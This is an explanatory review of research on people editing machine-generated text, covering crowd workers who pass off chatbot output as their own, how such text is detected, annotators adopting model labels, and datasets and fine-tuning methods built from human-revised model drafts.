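Experts' preferences may not extend to other readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred human writing to text from prompted models, while 516 college-educated general readers rated the AI text higher for quality. The general readers barely agreed with one another, and none of the AI text had been edited by a person. The reward model trained on LAMP did no better than chance (51%) at predicting which chatbot answers members of the public had preferred.

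Expert editing therefore affects both how trained writers rank AI prose and the results of at least some detectors. Its effect on general readers' preferences is much less certain, because only professional writers ranked the edited LAMP paragraphs.

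## Crowd workers who submit AI text as their own

Researchers gave drafts to the people who edited personal letters and LAMP paragraphs. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, sometimes choose to get a draft from a chatbot and submit it as their own writing. The buyer believes the worker wrote the text from scratch, and the worker has no guideline for how much to edit.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how often workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork marketplace, submitted AI text as their own. They reran a 2019 task in which workers condense the abstract of a medical paper into a summary of about 100 words, and paid $1 per summary. A chatbot can easily do this task, which is laborious for a person. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers produced 46 distinct summaries.

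General-purpose detectors did poorly on this kind of text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified only 6 of 10 summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on the task itself. Its human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from 2019, and its machine examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT produced from the workers' instructions. It was 99% accurate on held-out examples, and 97% accurate when the abstracts were held out too.

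The classifier put the probability of machine origin above 50% for 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) and above 98% for 15 of them (33%). These two thresholds give the range of 33% to 46%. With so few summaries, the sampling error is larger than that range suggests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 61% for the 50% threshold and from 20% to 45% for the 98% threshold.

The researchers also logged keystrokes and pasting. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, and the classifier, at the strict threshold, labelled the other five as human. This is weak evidence that the classifier rarely flags human text, since one that wrongly flagged 30% of human summaries would still pass all five about one time in six. Pasting is also weak evidence of AI use, because many workers pasted passages from the abstract. But in 13 of the pasted summaries, the longest passage shared with the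 abstract was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, and the classifier flagged 10 of those. The text pasted into these summaries mostly came from somewhere else, most likely ChatGPT.

These figures describe one task, unusually well suited to a chatbot, in mid-2023. Veselovsky and colleagues did not report how much workers changed what they pasted, because they compared the summaries with the abstracts, not with the chatbot's answers. All the ChatGPT text in the classifier's training data was unedited, so the 15 summaries it rated most likely to be AI-generated were probably close to the chatbot's draft. Workers who rewrote a draft thoroughly could be among the 26 who pasted something but whose summaries were classified as human.

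### Better summaries, but more alike

A month later, the researchers and several colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that caters to academic research. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), they gave 168 workers no instructions about AI and estimated, in three ways, that 33% to 35% had used it. In a second experiment that July, the estimate for workers without restrictions was 27.6%, and they summarize the two results as about 30%. Their new classifier did not use data on pasting, yet it flagged 55% of the summaries by workers who had copied text and 9% of the rest.

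The researchers measured the quality of each summary by counting how many of the abstract's essential keywords (those for the participants, treatment and outcomes) appeared in it. Summaries flagged as AI text kept 40.1% of the keywords, and the others kept 31.2%. In the 2019 study, this measure closely matched people's quality ratings. If anything, it favours the human summaries here, because they borrowed longer passages, including keywords, from the abstracts.

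To measure homogeneity, they compared summaries of the same abstract with each other using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2 × number of words in the shared series ÷ total number of words in both texts

"The vaccine did not cause autism" and "Vaccine exposure did not appear to cause autism" share five words in the same order. Doubling that number and dividing by the 14 words in both sentences gives a score of 71%. Summaries flagged as AI text had a homogeneity score of 45.6%, compared with 27.1% for the others.

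Some of this difference may come from the classifier, which picks out summaries that resemble ChatGPT's and so tend to resemble each other. The keyword result is more reliable because it also held when the researchers sorted the summaries by the workers' own admissions. These scores can't show how much variety the workers' editing restored, because the researchers did not report how similar ChatGPT's raw summaries were to each other. They generated 1,440 raw summaries to train the classifier and released their data, so someone could still calculate this.

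A buyer who checks summaries one at a time would therefore tend to prefer the AI-written ones and miss the loss of variety.

### Asking workers not to use AI

The second Prolific experiment randomly assigned 720 workers to nine conditions. Some were asked to summarise the abstract "in your own words", and others were told directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI models. Some saw the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy its text, and others couldn't copy or paste at all. The table shows the classifier's estimates of the share of workers who used AI.

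| Instruction | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Only the direct instruction combined with a hurdle came close to halving AI use. On its own, the instruction lowered the classifier's estimate by less than four points, but the share of workers who admitted using AI fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. The instruction seems to have changed what workers would admit more than what they did, even though the researchers had promised not to penalise anyone for their answer.

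Veselovsky and colleagues looked for two signs that workers had used AI. The first was four blank lines in pasted text, which came with answers copied from ChatGPT's website in a certain way. The second was finishing faster than a person could read at 400 words a minute and type at 80, which is about two and a quarter minutes for a 400-word abstract and a 100-word summary. Someone that fast can hardly have edited much. Of the 31 workers flagged by either sign, only 11 admitted using AI. Another 31 admitted it although neither these signs nor the classifier had flagged them. Those workers may have edited more, or used the chatbot for only part of the task.

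The drop in the classifier's estimates may also overstate the drop in use. A worker who can't paste has to retype the chatbot's answer and may reword it, which could get it past a classifier trained on unedited text. The direct instruction also lowered keyword retention by 6.2% among summaries classed as human. Workers may have written worse summaries without help, or the "human" summaries in the other groups may have included some good AI drafts that the classifier missed.

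### What buyers notice

By 2025, most researchers who bought text from crowd workers expected some of it to come from a chatbot. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. The rate was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. These are shares of researchers who noticed any AI use, not shares of text, and people worried about the problem were probably more likely to answer the survey. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions, which is close to the 2023 estimates, though the tasks and methods differ.

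A light edit can remove most of the signs researchers relied on. Of the 44 researchers, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style, 28 mentioned suspiciously fast work, and 14 mentioned leftover formatting marks. Only 14 mentioned similarity between different workers' answers. This is the only distributional property on the list, and it is the hardest sign for a worker to hide because workers don't see each other's submissions. Twenty-five of the researchers removed the AI text they found, and six kept it with no special treatment. AI text that nobody recognised stays in the dataset, so a filtered dataset may contain few raw chatbot answers but still contain many edited ones.

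*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports experiments on AI use in surveys. The researchers flagged participants who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere. One participant pasted in text containing words that pointed to a language model, then deleted those words before submitting the answer. The Czech translator at WMT may also have made changes to hide a machine draft.

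AI developers have the same problem with the people they pay to improve their models. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on internal documents and anonymous contractors, that contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's responses have lost their jobs for using AI to do it. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employs some of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian summary of a *New Scientist* investigation, reports that many paid trainers of advanced models use chatbots for their tasks against company rules. Neither report gives a rate or shows how much the contractors edited the AI output.

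The internal rules that Cox obtained suggest that reviewers rely on judgement to catch edited work. Reviewers are told not to use AI detectors, which the rules describe as unreliable, and to weigh the overall pattern of a contractor's work instead of a single clue. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would help people hide their use of AI.

### Adopting a model's label

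Many paid annotators write no prose and only sort texts into categories or pick the better of two chatbot answers. If a model suggested the choice, the artifact is that the annotator's labels agree with the model's more often than they otherwise would, and there is no writing style to detect.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. They mainly used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Five workers labelled each excerpt with any of 20 themes that applied, such as "not wanting to get the virus". A control group worked unaided, and other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had picked as suggested tags, as tags marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

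When workers did not see GPT-4's labels, a majority of the five chose the same label as GPT-4 40% of the time. When workers saw the labels, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented them. The majority therefore differed from GPT-4 60% of the time without the labels and 13% to 19% of the time with them. If we treat reviewing a label like editing a draft, review closed between 22% and 32% of the gap between GPT-4's labels and the unaided crowd's. Workers still adopted the suggestions when told that they came from AI.

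The change was large enough to alter what a researcher would conclude. In the unaided labels, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination, with 4 occurrences. In the labels made with GPT-4's suggestions, it had 19 and tied for second.

Showing workers GPT-4's suggestions also made the model look far better at the task. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers had seen Llama's suggestions. A developer who used the assisted labels as a test would be grading the model partly against its own answers.

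The unaided labels may themselves be wrong. Workers agreed only loosely on many themes, and a suggestion may have reminded them of one they had overlooked among the 20. Comparing the GPT-assisted labels with the Llama-assisted ones would help settle this, because if the suggestions only made workers more accurate, the labels should be similar whichever model was used. But if the data is meant to record how people's judgements differ, the convergence is a loss even if each label is defensible.

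Reviewing suggestions didn't save time in this experiment. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. Expert annotators in *The LLM Effect* (2024), however, worked 133.5% faster when they checked a model's topic labels instead of starting from nothing. They too agreed heavily with the model, and worked faster the more they agreed. Only 44% of the model's labels matched those experts chose unaided, so expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect.

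### Scoring labels without knowing the answers

A buyer who suspects that workers are copying a model's labels can't simply check whether they agree with each other, because workers who copy the same model agree very well. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the buyer label the questions with a language model too, and then look for agreement between workers that the model's labels don't explain. For questions with two possible answers, a worker's score is roughly:

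score = agreement with another worker on the same question − agreement with that worker's answer to a different question

The buyer's model must have given both questions the same label. Suppose the model labels 100 comments toxic, but careful readers would label only 60 of them toxic. Two careful workers agree on the same comment 80% of the time. Their answers to different comments agree 52% of the time by chance (0.6² + 0.4²), so the score is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. A worker who copies the model labels all 100 comments toxic, which matches a careful worker's answer 60% of the time whether the comments are the same or different, so the score is 0.

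Zhang and colleagues tested this on real labels after replacing some workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. On 10,461 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, the method separated honest workers from cheats with an average AUROC of 85%, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods. On labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, it beat the best alternative by only one or two points.

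The method works best when the buyer's model is the one the workers copied, which the buyer may have to guess. A more basic limitation is that the simulated cheats copied GPT-4 on every question without reading it. Schroeder's workers came closer to post-editing, because they considered each suggestion and usually accepted it. For workers who blend their own judgement with a model's, Zhang and colleagues can guarantee the scores only if the buyer's labels account for nearly all the agreement between different copies of the model's answers. That condition generally failed in their tests with five language models, and they conclude that catching such workers may require checking many answers against known correct ones.

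## Datasets built from machine drafts that annotators revised

Some people who hire crowd workers give them machine drafts to check. *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 107,885 examples built this way. Models trained on it did better on eight tests than models trained on a human-written dataset almost four times as large. But only 3.5% of the examples contain revised text, and the workers also labelled the drafts and discarded some, so the improvement can't be attributed to post-editing alone.

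WANLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) shows that another (the hypothesis) is true, shows that it is false, or does neither. The instructions for its workers use the premise "Pebbles the cat sat on the mat". This entails "Pebbles sat", contradicts "Pebbles is not on the mat" and is neutral towards "Pebbles purred", which may or may not be true.

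Researchers usually build natural language inference datasets by giving crowd workers a premise and asking them to write a hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI, the dataset Liu and colleagues started from, has 393,000 examples written this way. Workers who write many hypotheses tend to repeat a few patterns, such as adding "not" to make a contradiction, and a model can learn these patterns instead of the task.

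### From hard human examples to machine drafts

Liu and colleagues first trained a classifier, RoBERTa-large, on MultiNLI in five passes through the data. They then selected as seeds the quarter of examples (98,176) for which the classifier's probability for the correct label varied most from pass to pass. They called these examples ambiguous.

The researchers grouped each seed with the four examples of the same label whose representations in the classifier were most similar to its own. The examples in a group often shared a pattern of reasoning. In one group, the pairs relied on subtracting a part from a whole. For example, if 5% of routes lose money, the other 95% must break even or make a profit. The researchers showed each group to GPT-3 Curie, a mid-sized model from the GPT-3 family released in 2020, and asked for new pairs with the same relationship. For this group, it wrote the pair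 "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

GPT-3 produced 372,404 usable pairs. Software removed about 85,000 of them, mostly because the premise and hypothesis were identical. To find the hardest of the rest, the researchers ran each pair through the five versions of the classifier saved after each pass, and calculated:

variability = largest value, among the three labels, of the standard deviation of that label's probability across the five versions

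If the five versions give "entailment" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.28, so the pair scores at least 0.28. A pair scores close to 0 if all five versions are nearly certain of the same label. The researchers kept the highest-scoring half, with equal numbers of pairs for each label they had asked GPT-3 to illustrate.

### What the workers changed

Two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk reviewed each of 118,724 drafts. They could discard a draft, revise it with minimal changes or leave it alone, and they labelled every draft they kept. Liu and colleagues dropped the 9% of drafts that at least one worker discarded. They kept a revision only if both workers had revised the draft, and then picked one of the two versions at random. Revised text makes up 3.54% of the finished dataset, or about 3,800 examples. Workers revised more drafts than that, but revisions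 by only one worker weren't kept.

The researchers set this strict rule because workers in pilot tests who had more freedom to revise often simplified the drafts and brought back the habits that spoil human-written datasets.

Most revisions made the text more fluent or the relationship between the sentences clearer. About three quarters left the text no more than one word shorter or two words longer. One worker replaced "It" with "The power plant", and another changed "Violence will decline" to "Violence has declined" to match the tense of the premise. About a fifth of the revisions to hypotheses changed which pronouns appeared.

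The workers departed from the intended label more often than they revised the text. The researchers had asked for contradictions in a third of the drafts they kept, but the workers labelled only 15% of the final examples as contradictions. Even if the reviewed drafts were evenly balanced across the intended labels and every discarded draft was meant to be a contradiction, the workers must have given at least 12% of the final examples a different label from the intended one. That is more than three times the share of examples that contain revised text.

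### Models trained on WANLI

Liu and colleagues trained a separate copy of RoBERTa-large on each dataset and tested the copies on examples from other sources. The table also includes a model trained on a set of the most ambiguous MultiNLI examples, the same size as WANLI's training set.

| Test | What it tests | All of MultiNLI (393,000) | Ambiguous MultiNLI (103,000) | WANLI (103,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
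| NLI Diagnostics | A range of linguistic phenomena | 68.5% | 65.0% | 72.7% |
| HANS | Sentences that share words but may differ in meaning | 78.1% | 74.9% | 89.3% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 52.7% | 54.4% | 81.4% |
| Winograd NLI | What a pronoun refers to | 56.1% | 62.3% | 67.3% |
| NQ-NLI | Proposed answers to questions | 62.3% | 62.1% | 64.2% |
| Adversarial NLI | Examples people wrote to fool models | 32.4% | 32.7% | 41.1% |
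| FEVER-NLI | Claims checked against Wikipedia | 68.3% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| BIG-Bench NLI | A mix of four entailment tasks | 64.7% | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| Average | | 60.4% | 61.0% | 71.4% |

An appendix to the paper gives WANLI a lower average of 69.4%, mainly because of a BIG-Bench score of 75.4%, but this is still well above MultiNLI's average. The researchers had used RoBERTa-large to select the drafts, which could have given WANLI an advantage when they tested that model, but WANLI also beat MultiNLI on all eight tests when they trained a different model, T5-base. MultiNLI did better on its own test examples, with 90% accuracy against 80% for WANLI.

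### What caused the gain

Liu and colleagues ran no ablations, which would have removed one part of their pipeline at a time to see what difference it made, because each variation would have required generating and reviewing another large dataset. But the effect of revision alone would be fairly easy to test. Someone with the original drafts could substitute them for the 3,800 revised examples, keep the labels and train the model again, which took three hours on one graphics processor. Training on the labels that GPT-3 was asked to illustrate would test the effect of human labelling just as easily.

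Even without these tests, revision is unlikely to have caused most of the gain, because it changed one example in 28, usually by a word or two.

The choice of hard seeds explains some of WANLI's advantage. Among MultiNLI subsets the size of WANLI, a random one averaged 58.1% and the ambiguous one averaged 61.0%. Selecting hard examples therefore added about 3 points, while WANLI scored 11 to 13 points above the random subset. Hard examples may be more useful as patterns for new examples than as training data, but this comparison can't show that.

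The filter for hard drafts is more difficult to assess because earlier evidence for training on ambiguous examples came from human-written text. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) found that selecting examples by how a model's predictions behave during training affects performance differently for synthetic and human data.

Human labelling probably mattered, since at least 12% of the labels would have been different without it. Nine percent of the drafts were discarded, including any that a worker thought would take too much work to fix. *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (2023), another study of generated training data, has people correct labels and remove unsuitable examples as separate tasks, neither of which involves rewriting text.

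Later work achieved a similar gain with no human review. Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, had one Google model write premises in 38 kinds of text, from recipes to legal documents. A second model, tuned on MultiNLI, added a hypothesis and a label to each. The researchers tested models on 11 datasets for judging whether a text is consistent with the facts in its source. The average AUROC for the middle of three model sizes was 77.8% after training on MultiNLI, 79.7% on WANLI and 84.7% on the fully machine-made data. The order was the same for the other two sizes.

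The fully machine-made set is more than six times as large as WANLI and came from much bigger models, so comparing the two can't isolate what WANLI's workers contributed. But the set still performed about as well after Hosseini and colleagues cut it to MultiNLI's size, so machine-written examples can beat human-written ones without any editing. They can do so even with imperfect labels, as the automatic label matched the majority view of three human annotators in 80% of a 490-example sample.

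### Cues that give the label away

A label-revealing cue is a feature of the text that lets a model guess the label without reasoning. The usual test for such cues is to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should do no better than guessing, which gives 33% accuracy when the labels are balanced. Liu and colleagues found that such a classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on a MultiNLI subset of the same size. The cues in WANLI's hypotheses therefore raised accuracy about 8 points above guessing, half as much as those in MultiNLI.

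WANLI has its own cues, however. Words such as "second" and "was" are associated with particular labels for no obvious reason, and Liu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 introduced these associations. A classifier given only WANLI's premises scored 42.9%. MultiNLI can't have premise-only cues, because each premise appears with all three labels.

Not every difference involves the labels. The United States accounts for 46% of the places mentioned in WANLI and 26% of those in MultiNLI.

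Unrevised machine text can contain much stronger cues. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that crowd workers had followed for SNLI, an older dataset based on photo captions. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses was 72% accurate on SNLI and 86% to 96% accurate on the models' versions. One reason is that GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict captions that described people doing something else.

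An editor would have found little to correct in these pairs. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand and agreed with 94% of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI (93%). Swimming in a pool does contradict hiking in the wilderness, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" becomes a cue to the label only when it appears thousands of times.

WANLI has weaker cues than its human-written counterpart, even though annotators revised little of its text. The most likely reasons are two steps that came before annotators saw the drafts. Each prompt was built from a different group of human examples, and a filter removed pairs that the classifier could label easily.

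The lack of variety in unrevised text may also limit how much a model gains from more of it. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), a study of text classification in many languages, found that synthetic and human-labelled data were about equally useful up to 100 examples. Beyond that, performance kept rising with human-labelled data but levelled off with synthetic data.

### Feeding edited replies back to the model

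WANLI's workers reviewed one batch of drafts, but dataset builders can also train the drafting model on the edited text and have it write the next batch. Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection* with counter-narratives, which are calm, factual replies to hate speech. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 880 pairs of hateful comments and replies, written by 20 experts from two campaign groups, and had it write new pairs.

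Three interns with two weeks' training in counter-narratives reviewed the drafts. They approved good pairs, edited those that were easy to fix and discarded the rest. One draft defended Jews against a conspiracy theory about the 9/11 attacks by saying that "Muslims" had committed them. The reviewer changed this to "al Qaeda extremists" and left the rest of the reply unchanged.

After each loop, the researchers added about 500 accepted pairs to the training data and retrained GPT-2 on all of it. They measured repetition by how many word sequences occur more than once in the new pairs, and novelty by how little the new pairs' vocabulary overlaps with that of all earlier pairs.

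| Loop | Drafts discarded | Drafts accepted unedited | Edit rate of accepted pairs | Repetition | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 1.5% | 44% | 3.8 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 64.1% | 1.9% | 41% | 5.0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 47.3% | 5.7% | 35% | 5.9 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 39.0% | 10.9% | 27% | 8.0 | 0.74 |

As the drafts became easier to accept, repetition in the accepted text more than doubled, even though reviewers were still making more than one edit for every four words in the last loop. By then, over half the pairs were about Muslims, while some other targets of hate were disappearing from the data. The reviewers described the pairs they left unedited as somewhat stereotypical, with replies such as "you cannot say this about an entire religion". Each new version of GPT-2 was then trained on more of these unedited pairs.

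The hateful comments lost variety faster than the replies. Novelty fell from 0.76 to 0.46 for the comments and from 0.81 to 0.74 for the replies.

Reviewers added fewer new words than GPT-2 did. In the first loop, 10% of the vocabulary was words new to the dataset that came from reviewers, and 19% was new words from GPT-2. By the fourth loop, the figures were 3% and 5%. The instructions asked for minimal edits, so reviewers had less opportunity to add words.

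The experiment did not include a run in which GPT-2 trained repeatedly on its own unedited drafts, so it can't show whether editing slowed the loss of variety. Studies of model collapse examine that kind of training.

Fanton and colleagues then changed the model's input, running four versions side by side with hateful posts from another dataset, labels for the targeted group, arguments from a debating website, or all three. Repetition fell from 8.0 to between 5.5 and 6.0, and the new pairs covered the targeted groups more evenly. The edit rate rose to between 31% and 37%, so heavier editing may have helped a little. But earlier loops with similar or higher edit rates had still become more repetitive, so the new material seems the more likely cause. Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering*,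 later used 19 configurations of the method to produce over 3,000 edited dialogues.

GPT-2, a very old model, once wrote a reply defending "muggleborns", a persecuted group in the Harry Potter books. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, so reviewers today would probably discard and edit less. That would save them work, but it would also leave more of the model's repeated phrasing in the training data.

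### Training on raw and edited versions of the same data

Neither WANLI nor the GPT-2 experiment compares models trained on raw drafts with models trained on edited versions of those drafts. *InstructLR* (2025), a method for building fine-tuning data in three West African languages, doesn't isolate the effect of human revision either. Its automatic checks accepted 86% of 50,000 drafts, corrected 5% and sent the remaining 9% to people. The paper compares the finished data with machine translations of the same French instructions, so any difference reflects the whole method.

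In *Basque and Spanish Counter Narrative Generation*, Bengoetxea, Chung and colleagues (2024) directly compared raw and post-edited machine translations as training data. They used Google's system to translate 6,654 English pairs of hateful comments and replies into Spanish and Basque, and professional translators post-edited the results. The researchers then fine-tuned mT5-base, a small and now old multilingual model, on each version separately. Two annotators rated 20 replies from each model on five qualities, including relevance and grammar, without knowing which model had produced them.

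| Training data | Distinct replies edited | BLEU | Repetition in the model's replies | Average human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, raw | – | 7.9 | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| Spanish, edited | 16% | 11.2 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Basque, raw | – | 4.6 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| Basque, edited | 89% | 6.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |

The Basque ratings here are averages of the five published scores, because the paper's overall figures for Basque (3.0 and 3.9) don't match them.

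Models trained on post-edited text did better on every measure in both languages, and their replies were less repetitive. This is the best evidence for revision among these datasets, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The BLEU scores compare each model's replies with post-edited references, which favours models trained on post-edited text. The same thing happened with the post-edited Czech translations. The human ratings avoid this problem but cover very few replies.

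The size of the gains is also hard to explain by editing alone. Translators changed 16% of the distinct Spanish replies and 89% of the Basque ones, yet BLEU rose by about 41% in both languages. In Spanish, the rating that improved most was how well a reply addressed the hateful comment (from 2.3 to 3.6), although the translators mainly fixed grammar and mistranslations. Bengoetxea and colleagues used the same random seed throughout and report one result for each model, so some of the difference could be chance. Training with several seeds would show how much. The data also includes no Spanish or Basque replies written from scratch, so it can't be used to measure how much of the gap to human-written training data the editing closed.

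## Edited chatbot answers and clinical notes as fine-tuning data

The Spanish and Basque models learned by imitating finished translations, without the drafts behind the edited versions. A developer who keeps each draft with its edited version can instead train a model to prefer the edited one. The choice between these methods determines whether the model also learns the machine phrasing that the editor left in place.

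### Imitation and preference pairs

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of every token in the edited text:

imitation loss = −Σ log P(token, given the prompt and the tokens before it)

Suppose a chatbot drafts "The clinic opens at nine and offers a wide range of services", and an editor who knows the opening hours changes "nine" to "eight". Fine-tuning on the edited sentence trains the model to write "eight", but it equally trains the model to write "a wide range of services", which the editor left unchanged.

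Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on preference pairs, uses both versions:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × (shift of edited text − shift of raw draft))

A text's shift is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training. The logistic function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Suppose training raises the probability of "eight" from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers that of "nine" from 0.6 to 0.3. The shifts are 0.92 and −0.69, a difference of 1.61. If training also doubles the probability of "a wide range of services" after either word, both shifts rise by 0.69 and the difference is still 1.61, so the loss is the same whether the model uses the phrase more or less.

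When the two versions are compared, the unchanged words before the edit cancel exactly, while those after it cancel only approximately because they follow different words in each version. A pair therefore barely teaches the model the artifacts an editor missed, but doesn't discourage them either. The reward models trained on professional writers' edits had a related limitation and also needed examples of human writing.

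DPO also has a weakness that imitation lacks, because its loss falls whenever the gap between the two versions widens, even if the model would never write either. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in a multilingual language model trained on human post-edits of machine translations. For English–Russian, before this training, the model often translated its instructions instead of the text, and it scored 65.1 out of 100 on a trained quality metric. Preference pairs alone raised the score only to 72.9, while imitation raised it to 93.6, close to the post-edits' 93.8. For English–German, which the model could already translate, pairs alone did slightly better than imitation (97.2 against 97.0).

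The best results in both languages (94.8 for Russian and 97.6 for German) came from imitation followed by training on an objective that combined imitation and preferences. Imitation teaches the model to produce text like the post-edits, and pairing each draft with its post-edit adds information about what was wrong with the draft. More than half of the Russian drafts had needed no editing, so they could be used for imitation but not for preferences, because the two texts in each pair were identical.

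Pairs made by editing may also be more useful for training than ordinary preference pairs, in which someone ranks two separately written responses. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that pairs differing only in the rewriting of one passage an annotator had disliked worked better than ranked pairs. However, only the models trained on edits had first been trained to imitate revised responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs.

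### Chatbot answers edited to order

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which one group of people criticised chatbot answers and another group edited them. The NVIDIA researchers took prompts from user-shared conversations and had a range of models write two answers to each. More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries took part, and they were not allowed to use language models.

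Three to five people wrote feedback on each answer, in 2 to 10 sentences that began with a rating from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Annotators working on science and programming needed relevant qualifications. Wang and colleagues gave the editors only the three opinions that agreed most closely, since outliers tended to be mistaken. They left out answers that most annotators had rated "perfectly helpful" or "not helpful". WANLI's workers could likewise discard drafts that would take too much effort to fix.

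At first, many editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed. The research team inspected the disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right much more often. The team's explanation is that an editor who admits a serious problem has to fix it, while a feedback writer does not. The edits that ignored the feedback shortened answers by 122 characters on average, perhaps because deleting is easier than writing. When editors redid these tasks and followed the feedback, the answers grew by 33 characters on average.

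Editors also summarised their changes, and a language model compared each summary with the feedback. If a comment seemed to have had no effect, the researchers removed it from the training data. This check ensured that the remaining feedback matched the edits, but did not test whether the edits were good.

One answer, about 300 words long, explained "tourism marriage" in a numbered list with bold labels. A feedback writer called the item on "unique experiences" generic and unnecessary. The edit that the researchers counted as good deleted that 22-word item and left the rest of the wording alone. The edit they counted as bad also deleted another item and added that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad. Readers might find this addition useful, but nobody had asked for it. Holding editors to the feedback made the data more consistent and discouraged them from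 adding anything of their own.

The final training data contains 14,461 edited answers. Average length changed by less than 10% except in programming, where answers grew by 35%, probably because editors added comments and covered more cases. Some individual answers grew or shrank by much more than the average. For general questions, the average change was 34 characters, with a standard deviation of 758. Wang and colleagues do not report an edit rate, but they say the edits preserved most of the original tokens.

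That caused trouble when they trained a model to imitate the editors. Given an answer and feedback, the model returned the answer unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the feedback named clear faults. The researchers suspect that it learned to copy because editors leave most of an answer alone, so copying predicts most of the edited text correctly. To fix this, they trained a reward model to prefer good edits over stray edits and unedited answers, then used it for reinforcement learning, which stopped the copying.

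### What the feedback and edit models achieved

The finished system used one model to write feedback on an answer and another to edit the answer. Wang and colleagues tested it mainly on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. A GPT-4 model scores each answer by comparing it with one from an older GPT-4. One pass of feedback and editing raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8. The score of a stronger model, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, rose from 85.0 to 87.0, a gain within the margin of error.

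Larger gains for the stronger model came from generating many versions and selecting the best. The best of 16 unedited answers scored 88.5. Editing eight answers with more feedback and then picking the best took about the same amount of computing and scored 91.0, so editing seems to have helped beyond selection alone. When a newer model picked the best answer, the score was 92.7, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, two strong models in early 2025.

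Human annotators saw a smaller difference between the full system's answers and the unedited model's. Of 44 usable prompts, they preferred the system's answer on 16, the unedited model's on 7 and neither on 21. If the system made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

The feedback mattered most on hard requests. A version of the edit model trained without feedback did well on a benchmark of easier questions but scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, no better than the unedited answers. Edited texts alone may not show a model why the editor made each change.

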